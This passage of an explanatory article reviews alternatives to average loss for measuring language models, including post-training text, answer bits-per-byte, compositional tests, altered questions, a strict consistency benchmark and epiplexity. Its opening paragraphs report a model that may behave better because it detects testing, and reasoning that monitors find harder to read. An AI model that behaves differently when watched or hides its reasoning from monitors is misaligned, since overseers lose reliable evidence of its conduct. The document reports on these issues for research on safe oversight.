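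As further evidence, Kaplan compares four Claude models that had the same post-training. In an automated audit, where lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour, Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. The models with larger and stronger base models did better, which suggests that such models generalise better from alignment training. But Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to detect that it was being tested, which may have improved its behaviour. The comparison also varies the base model, not the amount of reinforcement learning, so it does not directly test the effects of limiting pretraining.

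Pachocki's concern about monitoring supports the opposite conclusion. Kaplan accepts OpenAI's finding that models can do more without a chain of thought as their loss falls. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is somewhat harder to read, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its chain of thought when asked. Kaplan replies that pretraining also improves the models used as monitors. On balance, he considers it riskier to limit pretraining while leaving reinforcement learning unchecked.

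A stronger monitor may be better at spotting harmful actions, but it cannot read reasoning that the other model never wrote down. Pachocki hopes to give monitors direct access to a model's internal activity, which might help, but OpenAI is still working on this. Neither company has published an experiment that compares a strong base model given light reinforcement learning with a weaker base model given enough reinforcement learning to match its capability. Without one, it is hard to say which route a safety rule should favour.

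However that dispute is settled, a limit based on loss alone would let through models like o3 and would be easy to evade. A low loss could still trigger closer scrutiny, since it is good evidence that a model is at least fairly capable. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning, and Pachocki's proposal combines it with other measurements.

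## What can be measured instead of, or alongside, average loss?

Some alternatives to average loss still use the model's probabilities, but measure them on newer text or only on the correct answers to questions. Others check the model's answers to questions it should not be able to answer from memory. One newer proposal tries to measure how much structure there was to learn.

### Text written after training

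A document written after training ended cannot itself have leaked into the training data. In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) measured how much harder such text is to predict. They trained a model with 287 million parameters on articles published up to September 2017 and tested it on articles from 2018 and 2019. Its perplexity alone would have been hard to interpret, because perplexity also rises in months with longer documents. They therefore trained an identical model on the same amount of text, some of it from 2018 and 2019, and scored both models on the same test articles. The table gives perplexity per word.

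| Test articles | Training included 2018–2019 | Training stopped in 2017 | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 21.11 | 22.45 | 2.0% |
| News, larger collection | 18.38 | 21.33 | 5.1% |
| Scientific abstracts | 21.38 | 23.07 | 2.5% |

The gap was larger for articles written longer after the end of training. Predictions of names and numbers worsened most. Lazaridou and colleagues also picked out 287 words in the news articles that were new or had suddenly become common, such as "Novichok", the nerve agent used in a 2018 poisoning. The older model's perplexity on these words was about 110 overall. It was 695 the first time such a word appeared in a document, but only 76 the second time if the first was still in the model's context, because the model could then copy the word. If the first was no longer in the context, perplexity on the second was 2,719.

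*Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compares how far 14 open models could compress text from each month between 2017 and 2023. It treats the latest text, from 2023, as unseen because that year was recent when the models came out. The table shows compressed size as a percentage of the original for two of Meta's LLaMA models.

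| Text | 7 billion, 2017–2022 | 7 billion, 2023 | 65 billion, 2017–2022 | 65 billion, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 7.42 | 7.75 | 3.57 | 4.67 |
| BBC news | 8.13 | 8.53 | 7.24 | 7.99 |
| Code | 4.16 | 4.45 | 3.30 | 3.76 |
| Research papers | 9.28 | 9.19 | 8.39 | 8.38 |

On Wikipedia, the larger model needed 31% more bits for articles from 2023 than for those from the earlier years, while the smaller model needed only 4% more. Part of the larger model's lead on the older articles therefore probably came from memorising them. It still needed 40% fewer bits than the smaller model on the 2023 articles, compared with 52% fewer on the older ones. Neither model got worse on research papers, perhaps because the style of these papers changes little.

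Changes in the text itself explain some of these differences. The file compressor gzip, which is not trained on any data, also did 2% worse on news from 2023. But the Wikipedia test followed the same 500 articles from month to month, so the 2023 versions must still have contained a good deal of old text. A test on entirely new articles might have shown a larger gap.

Current versions of this test keep replacing the text. Uncheatable Eval's *LLM Compression Leaderboard (Base Model)* scores base models on material from roughly the previous two weeks, including code, papers, news and fan fiction. In late November 2026, Google's Gemma 4 31B ranked first, compressing the text to 6.29% of its original size on average, or about 0.50 bits per byte.

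The average still depends on the mix of sources, as it did in Paloma. Qwen3.5-4B averaged 7.28%, ahead of the 7.53% for Llama 2 13B, a 2023 model with three times as many parameters. Qwen was better on all the code and research papers, and on Wikipedia in other languages. But Llama was better on English Wikipedia, fan fiction and news (8.05% to Qwen's 9.18%), even though its training data ended in 2022.

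Testing on fresh text deals with leakage better than searching for copies, because it doesn't require access to the training data. But the text has to be replaced regularly, since later models may train on it once it is published, and replacing it makes scores from different months hard to compare. A new program or article can also contain old material, so a good score may still depend heavily on memorisation. Uncheatable Eval also covers only base models. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation* (2025) describes a way to test finished chatbots on recent papers. Every six months, a program turns new papers into questions about the order of passages, missing text and what comes next. An update in May 2026 added results for models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

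### The probability of the right answer

Another option is to keep an existing benchmark but score the loss on its correct answers instead of accuracy, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did. In bits-per-byte, the score for one question is:

answer bits-per-byte = −log₂ p(correct answer | question) / bytes in the correct answer

Suppose two small models are asked "What is the capital of Australia?" and both answer "Sydney". The first gives "Canberra" a probability of 1/4,096, which is a loss of 12 bits, or 1.5 bits per byte. The second gives it 1/256, which is a loss of 8 bits, or 1.0 bits per byte. Accuracy is zero for both, but the second model is closer to answering correctly.

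This matters to developers because they usually try out ideas on small models, which fail most hard questions. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of score by their ratio of signal to noise. Signal is the difference between the best and worst models' scores, divided by the average score. Noise is how much one model's score fluctuates over its last few checkpoints, also divided by its average. On Minerva MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems, the ratio was 1.9 for exact answers and 88.6 for answer bits-per-byte.

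They then compared models trained on 25 datasets, counting how often, across all pairs of datasets, the one that looked better with 150 million parameters also looked better with 1 billion. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Benchmark | Usual score | Answer bits-per-byte |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing an ending) | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| HumanEval (writing code) | 74.3% | 95.7% |
| Minerva MATH | 51.0% | 90.0% |
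| GSM8K (school maths) | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 73.3% | 72.7% |
| Average score over 30 tasks | 77.0% | 83.7% |

These figures may make answer bits-per-byte look better than it is, because each column uses the same metric for small and large models. The 90% for Minerva MATH means that small models' bits-per-byte predicts large models' bits-per-byte, but most users care about whether the large model gets the answer right.

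In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested that harder prediction. They trained 1,050 models with 4 million to 1 billion parameters, covering the same 25 datasets, and used the probability that small models assigned to the correct answers to predict the accuracy of the largest ones. For two coding benchmarks, the share of correct predictions rose from roughly chance to about 80%. For Minerva MATH and GSM8K, it stayed near chance, and passed 80% only when they predicted the probability that the large models assigned to the correct answer instead of their accuracy. So the figures for mathematics above may be of little use for predicting which dataset produces a model that solves more problems.

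Another reason for caution is that, in the small models, the total probability of all the answer options, right and wrong, predicted large models' accuracy about as well as the probability of the right answer alone. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that a high total may reflect only exposure to the subject. Once the test models were nearly as large as the target model, ordinary accuracy tended to predict better, since it also depends on the wrong answers.

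Answer bits-per-byte was more useful for forecasting a large model's score. Using it with models of up to about 1 billion parameters, Heineman and colleagues predicted a 13-billion-parameter model's average score on 30 tasks to within 0.4%, compared with 2.3% using the usual scores. But using bits-per-byte instead of the usual scores increased the error from 7.6% to 27.8% on SQuAD, which asks questions about a passage, and from 3.5% to 18.6% on quiz questions from *Jeopardy!*.

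Measuring loss only on a benchmark's answers focuses on the tokens that matter for a task instead of averaging over thousands of easy ones. It is also much less noisy than accuracy when models are weak. It does not correct for leakage, since a model that has memorised the benchmark will encode the answers in very few bits.

### New combinations of known parts

None of these scores can separate recall from inference, but a test can if its designers control the training data and leave out particular combinations of familiar parts, as SCAN and COGS do. BLiMP instead compares pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, and needs no separate training.

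| Test | Relevant training examples | Test item | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN | "jump" → JUMP; "walk twice" → WALK WALK | "jump twice" | JUMP JUMP |
| COGS | "A hedgehog ate the cake", with its logical formula | "The baby liked the hedgehog" | A formula in which the hedgehog is the thing liked |
| BLiMP | None | "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla" | A higher probability for the first |

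Lake and Baroni introduced SCAN in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018). With a random split of the commands, their recurrent networks answered nearly all the test items correctly. When "jump" appeared in training only on its own, the best network was correct on about 1% of the new commands containing it. The networks had learned how "twice" applies to "walk" and "run", but not to verbs in general. Kim and Linzen found a similar gap in *COGS* (2020), where their models scored 96–99% on new sentences of familiar kinds but 16–35% on new combinations.

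A random held-out sample would have revealed none of this. But such tests are reliable only if the designers know everything the model was trained on. Web pretraining data contains "hedgehog" as a grammatical object many times, whatever the COGS training set leaves out. In 2022, Kim, Linzen and Smolensky replaced the withheld words with made-up ones, and the pretrained model T5 did worse. Earlier results had therefore probably overstated pretrained models' ability to recombine words.

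The result can also depend heavily on the prompt. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Zhou and colleagues gave a large OpenAI model SCAN commands that needed longer sequences of actions than the examples it was shown. The model got 16% right with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and more than 99% right when the prompt led it to break each command into shorter ones first. Its weights were the same both times, so its loss on any fixed text was too. A poor SCAN score therefore shows that a model failed in that setting, but doesn't prove that it lacks the ability.

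BLiMP, published by Warstadt and colleagues in 2020, has 67,000 sentence pairs and works much like the grammar tests Hu and colleagues used. GPT-2 passed roughly 80% of the items, and people chose the same sentence as the designers about 89% of the time.

BLiMP's paired sentences can reveal errors that hardly affect average loss. Suppose that after "These casseroles", a model gives "disgust" a probability of 0.002 and "disgusts" 0.004, and gives the rest of the sentence the same probability in both cases. The model fails because it prefers the ungrammatical sentence. Swapping the two probabilities would make it pass and reduce the loss on the correct word by exactly 1 bit, which is only 0.001 bits per token when averaged over a 1,000-token document. Because each model compares its own two probabilities, BLiMP also avoids most of the problems caused by different tokenizers. But it covers only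 the constructions its designers chose and measures little besides grammar.

### Altered questions

Testers can check for memorisation in a model whose training data is secret by changing details of a benchmark question that should not affect whether the model can solve it. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then filled the blanks to produce 50 versions of each. A model that has memorised the published answer instead of understanding the problem will fail when the numbers change.

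Most models scored somewhat worse on the new versions, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did. The scores of the strongest models, such as GPT-4o, barely changed. A harder variant added an irrelevant remark. For example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis, yet some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Scores on this variant fell by up to 65%. Even o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, lost 17.5 percentage points.

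Altering a test's questions addresses leakage from memorised answers, and it takes far less work than writing a new test such as GSM1k. It works less well when a model has trained on many similar problems, because the model may have learned the template. New numbers can also make the arithmetic harder, so a small drop in score doesn't necessarily mean that the model had memorised anything. The main results are for models from 2024, which are now far behind current ones.

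### Getting it right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) combines altered questions with repeated attempts to test current models. Its 544 simple questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that have different names, wording or layout. In one question, the model must count the coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

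Every model answered each question six times. The usual score is the share of correct answers. The strict score is the probability that 16 answers, four drawn at random for each question in a family, are all correct. If c₁ to c₄ are the numbers of correct answers out of six, a family's strict score is

C(c₁, 4)/15 × C(c₂, 4)/15 × C(c₃, 4)/15 × C(c₄, 4)/15

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four of the correct answers, and 15 is the number of ways to choose four of all six. A model that gets everything right scores 1. If it makes a single mistake in its 24 attempts, one factor becomes 5/15, so the family's score falls to one third, although 96% of the answers were correct.

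| Model | Single try | At least one of 16 right | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 100% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 100% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 100% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |

These five averaged 86% on the strict score, where small differences in the usual single-try score became large. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on the single-try score and 29.4 points behind on the strict one.

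Some of this drop is expected, since any test gets harder if one error spoils 16 answers. A model that is right 97% of the time would get 16 in a row right only 61% of the time if its errors were random. The top models did much better than that because their errors were concentrated on a few questions. Averaged over all 18 models tested, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the rest came from questions it got wrong only sometimes.

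If a model lacked a skill, it should fail several questions in the same family, but this happened only slightly more often than chance would predict. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5%, and would have scored 77.4% if its failures on related questions had been independent. However, different models often failed the same question. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, giving 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts, while the other three questions together had only 11 wrong answers. The models could evidently do the task, so something about that variant's picture or wording caused the failures.

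No measure based on text could detect most of the weaknesses, because visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. On mathematical and rule-following tasks, which are the most similar to SCAN, GPT-6.2 Astra had a strict score of 98.3%. Still, in 8% of wrong answers the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of noticing the changed detail, much like the models that subtracted the small kiwis.

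Extra reasoning helped with text far more than with images. Lowering the reasoning effort cut Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score on mathematical and rule-following tasks from 97.5% to 55.1%, but its score on vision tasks fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. The base model's loss was the same at both settings, so it could not have predicted this difference.

These percentages don't estimate how often models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of their calibration models had got wrong. However, 16 of the 18 models in the results came out after the team had finished collecting questions. Individual human testers got 90.8% of the original questions right on their one attempt, without a calculator or other tools. Nobody measured how consistent people are over repeats and variants, so we don't know whether a person would do better or worse than 86%.

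The strict score is more informative than loss or average accuracy for someone deciding whether to hand a task to a model, because it measures the finished model, including what post-training added. But it cannot separate the effects of pretraining, post-training and reasoning time, which a research team would want to do.

### How much there was to learn

A final loss of 0.8 bits-per-byte gives no indication of how much a model had to learn to reach it. The data might consist of a few simple patterns mixed with noise, or of rich structure that took a long time to absorb. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* proposes a way to separate the two. It uses the two-part code from the minimum description length principle, but allows only programs that finish within a time limit T. Among these, let P* be the program with the shortest total:

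P* minimises |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

Here X is the dataset, |P| is the length of the program in bits, and E is the expected value. The length of the best program, |P*|, is the epiplexity of the data. The expected number of bits needed to encode the data using that program, E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], is the time-bounded entropy, which measures how much of the data still looks random with that much compute.

Suppose that four programs are fast enough to model a dataset of a million bits:

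| Program | Length in bits | Bits to encode the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 |
| Uses simple patterns | 5,000 | 800,000 | 805,000 |
| Uses complex patterns | 60,000 | 650,000 | 710,000 |
| Also memorises many passages | 500,000 | 400,000 | 900,000 |

The third program has the shortest total length, so the epiplexity is 60,000 bits and the time-bounded entropy is 650,000 bits. The fourth program predicts the data best, but it is so long that its total is larger.

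The time limit makes the answer depend on the observer. For example, a secure random-number generator can expand a short secret seed into a huge file. A program with unlimited time could find the seed and reproduce the file from a short description, but a program with a realistic time limit could not. For the time-limited program, the file is nearly all entropy and has almost no epiplexity.

#### Estimating epiplexity

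Nobody can search through all possible programs, so the paper uses neural networks instead. The simpler estimate uses prequential coding, as in the earlier example that gave 11 bits. The researchers choose the model size and amount of training that give the shortest total code within the computing budget.

This estimate is convenient but not rigorous, because it subtracts one upper bound from another, and the result need not be an upper bound. The argument behind it also shows that a short program for the model exists, but not that the program would run within the time limit.

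A stricter method, requential coding, trains a student model on text that a teacher model generates. A sender and a receiver each keep a copy of the student. Sending each piece of the teacher's text then takes roughly as many bits as the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the student's predictions from the teacher's, which is small when the two already agree. Adding up these bits over training gives the length of a message from which the receiver can rebuild the student. Requential coding takes 2 to 10 times as long to compute as the simple estimate. The simple estimate is typically several times larger, but the two methods ranked datasets similarly in the paper's experiments.

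#### Where loss and structure come apart

One experiment used cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells that change at each step according to a fixed rule. The model was given a row of 64 cells and had to predict the row after 48 steps. Under rule 15, the pattern was simple and the model learned it almost at once, so both epiplexity and entropy were low. Under rule 30, the outcome looked random and the model made no progress, so entropy was high and epiplexity was close to zero. Under rule 54, the model kept improving as it trained, so epiplexity was high, while entropy was in between. Ranking the three by final loss would put rule 54 in the middle, although it had far more structure for the model to learn than the other two.

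A chess experiment was closer to language modelling. The researchers trained models on the same games in two formats, with the final position either after the moves or before them. Putting the position first made the text harder to predict, because the model had to infer how the players could have got there. This raised both entropy and epiplexity, so a developer who chose the format with the lower loss would have chosen the one with less to learn. The paper also reports that reordering data can improve performance on out-of-distribution tasks even when it makes the training loss worse.

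Unlike the other measures, epiplexity separates what a model learned from unpredictable noise. But it is mainly useful for choosing data rather than for evaluating a finished model. According to the paper, high epiplexity does not guarantee success on any particular task, because the structure a model extracts may be irrelevant to that task, as when a model that learned a great deal about chess is tested on law.

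The paper finds that epiplexity tracks performance across several data sources and helps to explain why training on text transfers more broadly than training on images. No one has tested whether it can predict which of two frontier models with equal loss will generalise better, and the full loss curves that outsiders would need to do so are rarely public. Zhang and Levin have since developed an approximation that training can optimise directly, according to *Compositional Objectives* (2026). Such an approximation would need its own checks, since a model might raise the approximate score without learning more useful structure.

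### Matching the measure to the claim

| Claim about a model | Measure that would support it | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| It predicts new text of the kind it was trained on | Bits-per-byte on a random held-out sample, without duplicates | How it does on other kinds of text |
| It copes with text written after its training | Bits-per-byte on later text, compared with a model trained on newer data | How much of the success comes from old facts and phrases |
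| A larger model trained on the same data will do well on a task | Answer bits-per-byte in small models, then accuracy near the target size | Whether the trend continues, especially in mathematics |
| It follows a rule of grammar | Minimal pairs, as in BLiMP | Other uses of language |
| It can combine familiar parts in new ways | SCAN or COGS, with controlled training data | Whether the skill carries over to ordinary tasks |
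| It did not get its benchmark score by memorising answers | Altered or new questions, as in GSM-Symbolic or GSM1k | Whether it trained on very similar problems |
| It gets simple tasks right every time | The strict score in *Humanity's First Exam* | How it does on hard or lengthy tasks |
| It uses distant parts of a long document | LongPPL together with long-context tasks | Whether its confidence is justified |
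| It will do well after fine-tuning | Results after fine-tuning, with flatness as a possible extra clue | How it responds to other kinds of post-training |
| It is more capable overall than a rival | A capability index covering both models | Where its abilities came from |
| Its training data had a lot of structure to learn | Epiplexity | Whether that structure helps with a given task |
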